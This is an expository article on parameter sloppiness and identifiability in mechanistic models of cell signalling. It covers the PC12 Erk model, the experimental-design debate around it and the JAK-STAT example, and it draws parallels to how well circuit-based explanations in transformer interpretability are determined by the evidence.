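# Parameter sloppiness and identifiability as limits on mechanistic explanations of networks

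## What it means for evidence to determine a mechanism

In a mechanistic model, the parts and equations stand for the parts and interactions of a real system. Biologists build such models of the proteins that carry signals inside a cell, and computer scientists have begun to build them of artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI. In both fields, many different models can reproduce all the observations equally well.

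Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence, under stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Systems biologists, who build mathematical models of living cells, have found that even when a model fits its data and predicts well, the data often leave most of its parameters almost undetermined. They call this pattern sloppiness. Researchers have more recently asked whether explanations of neural networks have a similar weakness, and the answer depends on what the evidence has to determine.

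### Proteins and neural networks

A cell responds to a hormone through a chain of chemical reactions: the hormone binds a receptor on the cell's surface, the receptor activates a protein inside, and that protein activates others. A modeller writes one differential equation for each form of each protein, giving the rate at which its concentration rises or falls. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, write the general form as

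dx/dt = f(x, p, u) and y = g(x, p, t)

Here x is the list of concentrations, u is the outside stimulus, and p is the list of parameters, the fixed numbers in the equations. Most parameters are rate constants, which set how fast each reaction runs. The function g describes what the laboratory can measure, which is usually much less information than x contains. An antibody may not distinguish the active form of a protein from the inactive one. Many instruments give only relative readings, so p must also include unknown scaling factors.

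Modellers can't measure most rate constants directly in a living cell, so they infer them by fitting, which means searching for the parameter values that bring the model's output closest to the data. They usually measure the misfit by least squares. They divide the difference between each measurement and its prediction by the typical size of the measurement error, square the result, and add up the squares. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the parameters that minimize this sum also make the observed data most probable.

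A neural network is also a web of interacting units with many parameters. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the outputs. Unlike a biologist studying a cell, anyone who has the trained network's weights can read every one of them, record the activity of every neuron on any input, and run the network again with any part altered.

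In biology, the modeller assumes the equations but doesn't know the parameter values. In a neural network, both are known exactly, but the evidence may not determine the simplified explanation, meaning a description short enough for a person to follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such descriptions.

### Two decay rates from three measurements

Two parameters are enough to show how numbers can escape the data. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two substances that decay at rates a and b, and an instrument registers only the total:

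y(t) = exp(−a t) + exp(−b t)

*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) uses sums of exponentials as its prototype of a hard fitting problem, because one rate can fall while another rises and the total hardly changes. *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?* (2009) gives the version with two rates and readings at three times. In the example here, the true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2, and the readings are at t = 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the exact totals for these rates and for two wrong guesses.

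| Time | a = 1, b = 1.2 (true) | a = b = 1.095 | a = 1.1, b = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | 1.157 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.185 |

Exchanging a and b leaves y(t) unchanged at every time, so no measurement of the total can show which rate is which. This is a failure of structural identifiability, which means that perfect, noise-free data would determine a parameter uniquely. In Wieland and colleagues' definition, a parameter is structurally identifiable if any two parameter sets with the same output must agree on its value. The rates a and b don't meet this definition globally, but they are locally identifiable because no other pair close to the true one gives the same output. In a model such as y = exp(−a b t), a and b are not even locally identifiable. Only their product affects the output, so a can take any positive value as long as b compensates.

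The guesses in the middle column show a different problem. Both change each rate by about 0.1. Raising the two rates together shifts the readings by 0.04 to 0.06, but moving them towards each other until they are equal shifts every reading by less than 0.003. An instrument with a typical error of 0.01 would not reveal that the equal-rates guess is wrong, although perfect data would.

Practical identifiability concerns whether the finite, noisy data at hand confine a parameter to a bounded range. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis* (2025) notes that the field has no universally accepted mathematical definition of it. Wieland and colleagues require every parameter to have a finite confidence interval. The two rates meet that standard when the error is 0.01, although the range still includes the possibility that they are equal. When the error is 0.3,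 they do not, because one rate could increase without bound, so that its substance was gone before the first reading, and the misfit would still be within the usual 95 per cent limit.

According to *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), more informative data can resolve a practical ambiguity, whereas a structural one generally requires measuring something new or changing the model. Here, more readings of the total would narrow the estimates of both rates, but only a detector that responds to one substance alone would show which rate belongs to which substance.

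### Stiff and sloppy directions

The standard tool for measuring all this begins with the Jacobian, J, a table with one row per measurement and one column per parameter. Each entry is the change in a prediction per small change in a parameter. In the example the entries are −t exp(−a t) in the column for a and −t exp(−b t) in the column for b. When every measurement carries independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher information matrix is

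F = JᵀJ / σ²

The matrix JᵀJ measures how strongly the predictions respond, relative to the noise, to small changes in each combination of parameters. For the true rates, its diagonal entries are 0.301 and 0.199, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.243. The off-diagonal entries are large because the two rates have nearly the same effect on the total.

The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the directions in parameter space along which these overlapping effects separate, and each eigenvalue is the squared response to a unit step in its direction. The larger eigenvalue, about 0.498, corresponds to 0.78a + 0.63b, roughly the sum of the rates. The smaller, about 0.0014, corresponds to 0.63a − 0.78b, roughly their difference. The standard error in each direction is σ divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the readings determine the sum about 19 times more precisely than the difference. With σ =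 0.01, the errors are about 0.014 for the sum and 0.27 for the difference, and the second is larger than the true gap between the rates, which is 0.2.

Parameter combinations that change a model's behaviour a great deal are called stiff, and those that hardly change it are called sloppy. A model as a whole is sloppy when it has more than two parameters and its sensitivities to these combinations spread over many orders of magnitude, roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the important combinations and the unimportant ones. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, show this pattern in models of cell signalling, combustion, power systems and many other systems. They note that a sloppy model of a biological network stays sloppy when the modeller sets every rate constant to one, so a mixture of fast and slow reactions is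 not the main cause.

A sloppy model can still predict well, as Transtrum and colleagues stress, provided the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. At t = 1.5, where nobody took a reading, the true rates give a total of 0.388 and the equal rates give 0.387. But if an experimenter removes the second substance, the true model gives 0.368 at t = 1 and the equal-rates model gives 0.335, a gap more than ten times larger than any in the original readings. Two models can match on everything observed and still differ in what they predict when someone removes a part, and removing parts is the main experimental method in the study of neural networks.

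The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix depend on the units chosen for the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues point out that switching a rate constant from hertz to kilohertz rescales its row and column by a factor of 1,000 but changes no prediction. The matrix is also a local measure. A continuous structural ambiguity, like the product of a and b above, gives an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and a practical one gives a small eigenvalue, but the swap of a and b produces neither because it is a jump to a distant point. Wieland and colleagues consider the matrix misleading for nonlinear models, since it can give a finite error for a parameter whose real range is unbounded. It can also overstate uncertainty. At a = b the two columns of J coincide and the smaller eigenvalue is zero, which suggests unlimited uncertainty about the difference between a and b, although the data limit it.

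Data can determine the parameters of a sloppy model if they are precise enough. Quinn and colleagues observe that the standard cosmological model of the microwave background is sloppy, yet the measurements are precise enough to determine all its parameters.

### A circuit in a small transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token's position. In each layer, components read from this stream and add their results to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes the two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" at the current position with "keys" at earlier ones and copies a "value" from the positions that match. Multi-layer perceptrons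 (MLPs) are blocks of neurons that transform the information at a single position.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a given behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found an unusually small one. Working at OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, and then studied simple tasks. In one of these the model has to close a string with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they drew has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

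1. At the opening mark, an early MLP produces two signals. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the "any mark" signal as its key, which directs it to the opening mark, and copies the "which mark" signal as its value. That raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The evidence for such a picture comes from interventions such as ablation, which replaces a component's activity with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average. Gao and colleagues froze nodes at their average activity over the training data. They found that the circuit was sufficient, because the model still did the task when they ablated everything else, and necessary, because performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit.

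Patching replaces the activity with its value on another input. For example, a researcher could run the model on a string that opens with a single quotation mark, insert the "which mark" signal from a string that opens with a double one, and see whether the model now closes with a double mark. The size of the effect is the task score before the patch minus the score after it.

Circuit discovery automates the search by scoring components or connections and keeping those that matter most for the behaviour. Gao and colleagues' method learned which nodes to delete, aiming for the smallest circuit that kept the task error to a chosen level. ACDC, a widely used alternative, starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time and deleting it if the score changes by less than a threshold.

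Researchers then grade the circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour on its own. One simple measure is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. The quotation-mark circuit is a favourable example because the training method was designed to produce small circuits; in ordinary models of similar quality, the circuits were roughly 16 times larger. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

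### Weights, circuits and interpretations

"Is the mechanism determined?" runs together three questions about a neural network, and they have to be kept apart.

Inferring a network's weights from its behaviour is the closest parallel to fitting rate constants, and behaviour does not determine the weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) notes that rotating the residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This structural ambiguity is as exact as the swap of a and b. It matters little to someone explaining one particular network, because they already have the weights.

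Even when everything about a network is known, including its weights, tests may not single out one subset of it as the circuit. Suppose either of two attention heads can do a job alone. ACDC deletes the first one it tests because removing it has no effect. The behaviour then depends on the other head, so ACDC keeps it. The order of testing therefore determines which head is in the circuit. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to order and threshold among ACDC's weaknesses. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for a behaviour in real models, and that alternatives are more common when the model's confidence in its answer is low.

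Any claim of uniqueness also rests on assumptions. For patching, *Position* (2026) lists three: that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the score measures the property of interest. Researchers often leave these assumptions unstated.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) brought the term "identifiability" from statistics to mechanistic explanations of networks. They define an explanation as a circuit paired with a mapping from its activity to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The mapping is consistent if running the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. More than one algorithm may meet this requirement for the same circuit.

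The range of inputs also matters. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes in their circuits kept the same meaning across all the training data.

Several explanations of one behaviour need not conflict, since they may serve different purposes or work at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues count two as incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but either posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two such rival circuits are more like the swapped decay rates, in that they are separate answers that pass the same test and may have no continuous path between them. They would not amount to sloppiness in the biologists' sense, which is a measured spread of sensitivities across many directions.

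## A growth-factor signalling model with 48 loosely constrained parameters

PC12 cells, a line derived from a rat's adrenal tumour, respond differently to two signalling proteins. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) makes them multiply, and prolonged treatment with nerve growth factor (NGF) turns them into nerve cells. Both proteins activate the enzyme Erk, but EGF does so only briefly, whereas NGF keeps it active. In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues (2004) built a mechanistic model of how one network could produce both responses. The model became the standard test case for sloppiness, and researchers disagreed for more than a decade about how well anyone could learn its parameters.

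### The model and its data

In the model, the signal passes from either receptor to a protein called Ras, then to Raf1, Mek and Erk, each activating the next. In two side branches, EGF can dampen Raf1 through the enzyme PI3K, and NGF can further activate Mek through a relative of Ras called Rap1. Active Erk also feeds back to switch off Sos, the protein that activates Ras.

Brown and colleagues turned this diagram into 28 differential equations with 48 rate parameters. Most of the reactions follow the Michaelis–Menten equation, the usual approximation for an enzyme E that converts a substrate S into something else:

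rate = kcat [E] [S] / (KM + [S])

Square brackets stand for concentrations. The parameter kcat is the maximum rate at which one enzyme molecule converts substrate, and KM is the substrate concentration at which the rate is half that maximum.

The data were 68 points in 14 time series, from seven experiments in four laboratories. Most came from Western blots, which use antibodies to measure the relative amount of a protein, so the fit needed 11 scaling factors in addition to the model's 48 parameters. Brown and colleagues were therefore estimating 59 numbers from 68 data points. The model reproduced the brief Erk response to EGF and the sustained response to NGF, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for every rate parameter spanned more than a factor of 50.

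Brown and colleagues changed each parameter by a factor of two while holding the others fixed, and the fit became significantly worse for 37 of the 48. Most of the parameters therefore matter, and their intervals are wide because other parameters can compensate for changes in them. Their simplest illustration is a protein that binds to a partner at one rate and comes off at another. If only the strength of the binding affects the cell, the data determine the ratio of the two rates, which is stiff, but both rates can double without any visible effect, so their product is sloppy.

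In the full model, the stiff combinations involve more than two rates. The stiffest is roughly a ratio between the rates that switch Ras and Raf1 off and the rates that switch them on. It mainly controls the response of many proteins in the first few minutes. The next stiffest involves the feedback from Erk to Sos and strongly affects Ras activity at around thirty minutes. About 80 per cent of the combinations are sloppy enough to vary by more than a factor of ten.

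### Predicting from an ensemble

With so much freedom left in the parameters, a prediction from the best-fitting set alone would be worth little, since another set that fits almost as well might give a different answer. Brown and colleagues therefore worked with an ensemble, a large sample of parameter sets that are all compatible with the data. They produced it in four steps:

1. They measured the misfit of a parameter set p by a cost C(p), which is half the usual least-squares sum.
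2. Starting from the best fit, a computer took a random walk through parameter space, using a Monte Carlo method that visits each set with a frequency proportional to exp(−C). Good fits turn up often and bad fits rarely.
3. Neighbouring steps of the walk resemble each other, so from more than 15,000 sets they kept 704 that were far enough apart to count as independent.
4. They ran the equations for a new experiment with each of the 704 sets. The average of the 704 curves is the prediction, and their standard deviation at each moment gives the error band.

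The data don't determine the answer if the band of predictions is wide. If the band is narrow, almost every acceptable parameter set gives the same answer. A measurement far outside a narrow band therefore counts against the model itself, because adjusting the parameters is unlikely to make the model fit.

The main test was whether blocking PI3K would prolong the Erk response to EGF. Brown and colleagues had expected it would, because they supposed that the PI3K branch cut the response short. The ensemble instead predicted, with little spread, that Erk activity would still be brief. When they treated PC12 cells with a PI3K inhibitor, the Western blot showed a brief response, as the model had predicted. This agreement was qualitative and did not confirm the exact shape of the curve.

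They also compared the model with other researchers' published experiments that disabled Ras or Rap1. Disabling Ras weakened the early Erk response to NGF, and disabling Rap1 weakened the later one, as the model predicted. With Rap1 disabled, the response was clearly brief within an error band of one standard deviation but ambiguous within two.

The data also only weakly supported including the PI3K branch in the mechanism. When Brown and colleagues deleted the branch and refitted the rest of the model, its smallest misfit to the data rose by only about 30 per cent and its predictions stayed similar. Later work reduced the model much further, to 12 parameters.

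### Why a prediction can be tighter than its parameters

*Think before you fit* (2025), a review of identifiability in systems biology, gives the rule behind this behaviour. Let g be the list of sensitivities of a prediction to each parameter, and let λᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix F. For small errors, the variance of the prediction is approximately

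gᵀ F⁻¹ g = Σᵢ (g · vᵢ)² / λᵢ

A sloppy direction has a tiny eigenvalue, so its term is large unless g · vᵢ is also tiny.

For the two decaying substances, with a measurement error of 0.01, the formula gives a standard error of 0.008 for the total at t = 1.5, which is smaller than the error of a single reading. The standard error for the amount of the first substance alone at t = 1 is 0.063, about eight times that of the total.

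Brown and colleagues' prediction band for the PI3K experiment was narrow because the predicted outcome depended mostly on parameter combinations that the earlier experiments had already determined. Predictions for other interventions could still be uncertain.

### Seventeen published models

One model might be a special case, so Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 models from the literature, including that of Brown and colleagues. The others covered daily rhythms, the cell cycle, metabolism and signalling in organisms from bacteria to humans, and had from about ten to more than 200 parameters.

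For each model, they took the published parameter values as the truth and measured how much the behaviour changed as the parameters moved away from them. They averaged the squared change in the concentration of every molecule in the model, over time and across the experimental conditions that the original modellers had considered. They then computed the Hessian of this average, the matrix of its second derivatives. At the published values, it is the Fisher information matrix for an ideal experiment that records every molecule continuously. They took the derivatives with respect to the logarithm of each parameter, so that a step meant a percentage change. Unlike the ordinary Fisher matrix, the result doesn't depend on the parameters' units, because changing the unit of a rate constant only adds a constant to its logarithm.

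All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the least constrained combination of parameters was over 1,000 times less certain than the most constrained.

Gutenkunst and colleagues also checked whether the stiff and sloppy directions lined up with single parameters, in which case a modeller could list the important parameters and ignore the rest. For each parameter, they compared how far it could move while the others stayed fixed with how far it could move when the others were free to compensate. These two ranges are equal only if the parameter lies along one of the directions. For most parameters the second range was much larger, so the directions were mixtures, typically of many parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues found them of little use as a guide to simplifying a model.

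They then calculated how tightly a generous amount of data would constrain the parameters. They assumed 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10 per cent error, from a system that the model describes perfectly. In most of the models, many parameters still had confidence intervals whose upper end was more than double the lower end.

### Measuring the parameters directly

If fitting can't determine the parameters, a biologist might prefer to measure them one at a time. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested this approach on Brown and colleagues' prediction of Erk activity after EGF stimulation with PI3K inhibited. Only 24 of the 48 parameters affect that prediction in the model, because the PI3K branch is blocked and the Rap1 branch responds only to NGF.

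A usefully tight prediction would require knowing all 24 parameters to within 25 per cent. Measuring even one rate constant that precisely inside a living cell would have been challenging. They next supposed that an experimenter had measured 23 and could place the last, the rate at which Raf1 activates Mek, only within a 1,000-fold range.

| Source of the parameter values | Uncertainty in individual parameters | Prediction for Erk |
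|---|---|---|
| Fit to the 14 time series | More than a factor of 50 for every one | Tight |
| Direct measurement of all 24 | Plus or minus 25 per cent | Tight, but slightly less so |
| Direct measurement of 23, rough estimate of one | Plus or minus 25 per cent for 23, a factor of 1,000 for one | Too uncertain to be useful |

In the last row, every parameter is better known than it was after the original fit, but the prediction is far worse. Leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 had an effect similar to leaving out the rate at which Raf1 activates Mek.

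Fitting the parameters together makes their errors compensate for each other. If one rate is too high, another shifts to cancel its effect on the data, and usually on the prediction too. Errors in separate measurements are unrelated, so they also alter the stiff parameter combinations, where a small change has a large effect. Measuring the parameters separately therefore works only if the measurements are both precise and complete.

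Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should judge a model by its predictions and not by its parameter values. They also cautioned that a model can fit and predict well while being wrong in important ways. For example, one pathway in a model, with suitably adjusted parameters, can reproduce the effect of two parallel pathways in the cell. A narrow error band on the model's predictions therefore doesn't show how many pathways the cell has.

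### Five complementary experiments

The 17 tests used the conditions that the original modellers had considered. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) asked what would happen if the experiments were chosen to constrain the parameters. They used the model of Brown and colleagues to simulate 164,500 possible experiments, each combining a dose of EGF, NGF or both with a hundredfold increase or decrease in the amounts of up to three proteins.

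Their method relies on the fact that information from independent experiments adds up:

F(total) = F(experiment 1) + F(experiment 2) + …

If one experiment constrains a combination of parameters poorly but another constrains it well, the two together constrain it well. Apgar and colleagues call such experiments complementary. They searched for a complementary set with a greedy algorithm, which picks the best single experiment, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the set most. They aimed to determine as many of the 48 directions in parameter space as possible to within 10 per cent.

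The best single experiment determined 29 directions. Five experiments brought all 48 directions and all 48 individual parameters within the limit. Because a greedy search can miss better combinations, five is an upper bound on the number needed. Twenty experiments chosen at random did not determine all 48 directions, and neither did the 20 that did best on their own. The experiments that do best on their own tend to provide much of the same information.

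Apgar and colleagues repeated the search with simpler experiments. When they changed only the doses, almost half of the parameters remained undetermined, no matter how many experiments they added.

| Changes allowed in each experiment | Parameters determined to within 10 per cent | Experiments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doses of EGF and NGF only | 25 | 2 |
| Doses and one protein | 45 | 17 |
| Doses and up to two proteins | 47 | 8 |
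| Doses and up to three proteins | 48 | 5 |

The Michaelis–Menten equation explains part of the gain. When the substrate is scarce, [S] is much smaller than KM and the rate is close to (kcat/KM)[E][S]. The rate then depends on the ratio of kcat to KM, so both can rise in proportion with almost no effect on it. When the substrate is plentiful, the rate is close to kcat[E] and barely depends on KM. In normal PC12 cells, many of the modelled enzymes work with scarce substrate. The fourth of the five experiments increases three proteins a hundredfold, each of them the substrate of another enzyme in the network, which pushes those enzymes towards their maximum rate. Measurements from the altered cells therefore give kcat, which can be combined with the ratio from an ordinary experiment to find KM.

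Contrary to Gutenkunst and colleagues, Apgar and colleagues concluded that large parameter uncertainties are not inherent in models of this kind and that the right experiments can reduce them. They also warned that a model fitted to an incomplete set of experiments could be badly wrong about any intervention, possibly including a new drug, that depends on parameters those experiments left poorly constrained. They argued that a set of experiments that complement one another would leave no such intervention if the model's wiring was correct.

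### How much of the gain came from more data

Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011), in *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"*, objected that part of the improvement came from a large increase in the effective number of data points. Transtrum (2017) compared the two data sets in a lecture, *Optimal Experimental Design*. Brown and colleagues had 68 readings of a few proteins, with an assumed error of 20 per cent. The five designed experiments recorded every protein at 100 time points with an error of 10 per cent, which amounts to about 200 times as many measurements. With these data all the parameters were identifiable, but the model was still sloppy because the eigenvalues spanned five orders of magnitude. Transtrum nevertheless said that the main conclusions of Apgar and colleagues stood.

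In *Reply to Comment on "Sloppy models…"*, Hagen, Apgar and colleagues (2011) restated their view that parameter uncertainty depends on the set of experiments and that the parameters are knowable in principle.

The 2010 search had used the true parameter values to choose the experiments, which no one could do in a laboratory. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) removed this advantage in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, which gives a better idea of how much the design itself contributed. They simulated one ordinary experiment with the published model, added noise, and fitted the parameters from a scrambled starting point. They used the fitted values, errors included, to choose the next experiment, then refitted and repeated. After six more experiments, the estimated uncertainty was below 10 per cent in every direction in parameter space. On average,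 two of the 48 fitted values were more than 10 per cent from the true values, and none was more than 30 per cent away.

Six randomly chosen experiments with the same number of readings reduced the uncertainty less. The designed approach also worked with only five time points per experiment instead of 100, but then needed up to 12 experiments. That comes to roughly 2,000 readings, about a tenth as many as before but still about 30 times as many as Brown and colleagues had. The comment was right that the original data were far too few for this purpose, but the choice of experiments also mattered.

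Predictions improved along with the parameter estimates. Hagen and colleagues compared the final fitted models with the true one under all 150,475 experiments in their pool. For active Erk, the largest error in each experiment was almost always below 10 per cent. All these results come from simulations in which the fitted model and the simulated cell had the same equations.

Hagen and colleagues also tested an incomplete model by adding a single weak reaction to the simulated cell and leaving it out of the fitted model. The model fitted the ordinary experiment and the first two designed ones, but after the third it could no longer fit the data. They saw this as a benefit because the procedure had revealed that the model was missing something.

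### When the model leaves something out

In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) reached a less encouraging conclusion about the same problem. Since every model of a cell leaves something out, they asked how the five designed experiments would affect the model of Brown and colleagues if the real cell were slightly more complicated than the model.

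White and colleagues simulated the experiments instead of performing them on cells. To stand in for the cells, they built a second model with the same network of interactions but more detailed chemistry. The original model uses the Michaelis–Menten equation, which treats an enzyme's action as a single step. In the detailed model, the enzyme first binds its substrate, and the pair then either separates unchanged or releases the product. This raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70. They fitted the detailed model to simulated data like those of the original study, used it to generate results for the five designed experiments, and fitted the 48-parameter model to those results.

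White and colleagues could not get the model to fit. With about 7,000 data points, a correct model should have a total squared misfit of around 7,000, but the lowest they obtained was 96,000. The fit failed even though they had chosen the parameters of the detailed model so that the Michaelis–Menten equation would be accurate to within 10 per cent for each reaction. An approximation that is accurate for each reaction separately can still be inaccurate when the reactions are combined in a network.

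To see what this did to the predictions, they added a term for the model's own error. Each data point became

data = model + σξ + fσξ′

where σ is the measurement error, ξ and ξ′ are independent random numbers with variance one, and f is the size of the model's error relative to the measurement error. A good approximation has f well below one. Here f was 3.7, which makes the effective error bars √(1 + f²), or about 3.8, times wider. The uncertainty in the parameters rose from the planned 10 per cent to about 40 per cent, still a great improvement on the original fit. But the predictions became useless. The error bars on a protein's activity now covered almost everything from fully off to fully on. Transtrum, a co-author, describes the outcome as "parameters without predictions", the reverse of what Brown and colleagues had found.

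This happens because a sloppy model's eigenvalues are spread evenly, with no wide gap between the details that matter and those that don't. Some systems do have such a gap. A gas law, for example, can ignore the motion of single molecules because any ordinary container holds so many of them. But when White and colleagues computed the detailed model's eigenvalues for the original experiments, they couldn't separate 48 important ones from 22 that the simpler model could safely omit. Experiments that make the data sensitive to the simple model's loose parameters also make them sensitive to chemistry that the simple model leaves out. Under the five designed experiments, about 60 parameter combinations in the detailed model had effects larger than the noise, and a model with 48 parameters can't reproduce 60 independent effects.

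The missing chemistry had little effect on the results of the original experiments, so the simple model could fit them and correctly predict similar experiments.

It is less certain how much predictive power the model really lost. The error term treats the misfit as random noise spread evenly over all the data. White and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for the signalling model, where the misfit has a clear pattern and is very bad in several time series. They suggest that a more refined error term might recover some of the predictions.

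White and colleagues also had a second case, which used real measurements of cell survival in the intestines of mice after two doses of radiation. Survival depended on whether the larger dose came first, and a six-parameter model of DNA repair reproduced this effect when fitted to 19 experiments, with f = 0.76. They then searched 21,870 possible experiments for those that would best determine the parameters, and carried out nine new ones and seven repeats. When fitted to all 35 experiments, the model had f = 2.0 and no longer reproduced the effect of dose order. This is better evidence than the simulation, because the complications came from living tissue and the model lost a result it had previously reproduced.

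The findings of Hagen and colleagues and of White and colleagues are compatible. Well-chosen experiments improve both parameter estimates and predictions when the model's equations hold under those experiments. When the equations don't hold, the experiments expose the model's omissions. A modeller can tell which case applies by checking whether the model still fits, but can't easily know beforehand.

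### Sloppiness belongs to a model and its experiments

The two groups' views ended up closer than their first papers suggest. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already written in 2007 that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to measure each parameter separately would not produce it. Apgar and colleagues showed how much well-chosen experiments could constrain the parameters. Calling the equations sloppy therefore makes little sense without saying what was measured and under which conditions. When Brown and colleagues counted only Erk activity as the output, for example, the number of parameters that significantly worsened the fit when changed by a factor of two fell from 37 to 9.

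White and colleagues go further and hypothesize that some systems are themselves sloppy, meaning that increasingly accurate models of them would keep adding parameters of intermediate importance. If so, no model of such a system could have both precisely known parameters and accurate predictions. Two examples are not enough to establish this hypothesis.

The choice of experiments then depends on what the modeller wants to know. *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning* (2024) describes a way to select only the data that determine the parameter combinations that a particular prediction depends on, leaving the others loose. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) recommends choosing between rival mechanisms by running the experiment for which their models' predictions differ most.

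Neither approach makes a loosely determined parameter informative about the cell. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) argues that when a model has more free parameters than independent constraints, its fitted values carry no reliable information about the underlying system, however detailed the mechanism looks. The paper's example is an oscillating system in which the cycle length barely constrains the individual rates. A smaller model does better there partly because it also uses a different kind of observation, that the system has two stable states, which removes sloppy directions before the modeller considers the cycle length.

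## Testing identifiability in the JAK-STAT signalling model

The PC12 model has 48 parameters, too many for anyone to check by hand which ones its data can determine. The usual tests are easier to follow in a model with seven parameters, which describes how cells respond to erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. The hormone activates a receptor on the cell's surface, and JAK2, an enzyme attached to the receptor, adds a phosphate group to the protein STAT5. Phosphorylated STAT5 molecules join in pairs and enter the nucleus, where they switch genes on. The molecules then separate, lose their phosphate groups and, after a delay, return to the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

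Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, fitted this model to published measurements. It has one equation for each form of STAT5:

| Form of STAT5 | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| x₁: unphosphorylated, in the cytoplasm | −p₁ u x₁ + 2 p₄ x₄(t − τ) |
| x₂: phosphorylated and single, in the cytoplasm | p₁ u x₁ − p₂ x₂² |
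| x₃: phosphorylated and paired, in the cytoplasm | ½ p₂ x₂² − p₃ x₃ |
| x₄: paired, in the nucleus | p₃ x₃ − p₄ x₄(t − τ) |

Here u is the measured activity of the receptor. The term x₂² appears because two molecules have to meet to form a pair. The factors of 2 and ½ appear because each pair contains two molecules. The delay τ is 10/p₄, so it adds no parameter.

The laboratory measured two quantities by Western blot, the phosphorylated STAT5 in the cytoplasm and all the STAT5 in the cytoplasm:

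y₁ = s₁ (x₂ + 2x₃) and y₂ = s₂ (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃)

The blots give only relative amounts, so the scaling factors s₁ and s₂ are unknown. With the rates p₁ to p₄ and the initial concentration x₁(0), that makes seven parameters. The other three concentrations start at zero.

### An exact trade-off

Suppose the cell contained twice as much STAT5 as the modeller thinks. Doubling all four concentrations doubles every term in the equations except p₂x₂², which quadruples. If p₂ is half as large, that term doubles too, and the whole system follows the same course at twice the height. Halving s₁ and s₂ then brings both readings back to exactly what they were. The same works for any other factor, so the data can determine only three products:

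p₂ x₁(0), s₁ x₁(0) and s₂ x₁(0)

Better blots cannot separate the four parameters involved. The modeller can remove the ambiguity by reparametrisation, rewriting the model in terms of quantities that the data determine. Here, each concentration becomes a fraction of x₁(0), and the three products replace the four parameters. The new model has six parameters and fits exactly as well, but it no longer gives the amount of STAT5 in the cell.

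Larger models hide such trade-offs, and modellers use algebraic programs to find them. Raue, Karlsson and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of approaches for parameter identifiability analysis of biological systems*, illustrate the problem with a substance that turns into another at a rate k. If the initial amount is A and the instrument registers s times the amount of the product, the reading is

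y(t) = s A (1 − exp(−k t))

A program called DAISY works by eliminating everything that nobody measures. In this example, differentiating the reading twice gives

d²y/dt² = −k dy/dt, where dy/dt = k s A at the start

The parameters now appear only as k and ksA. Perfect data would determine both, so k has one solution while s and A have infinitely many.

Another program, EAR ("exact arithmetic rank"), checks whether the parameters have independent effects on the derivatives of the reading at time zero. It assigns the parameters random whole numbers, such as k = 2, A = 3 and s = 5. A small change in A then changes the first two derivatives in the ratio 10 to −20, and a small change in s changes them in the ratio 6 to −12. These ratios are equal, so a change in one parameter can always cancel a change in the other.

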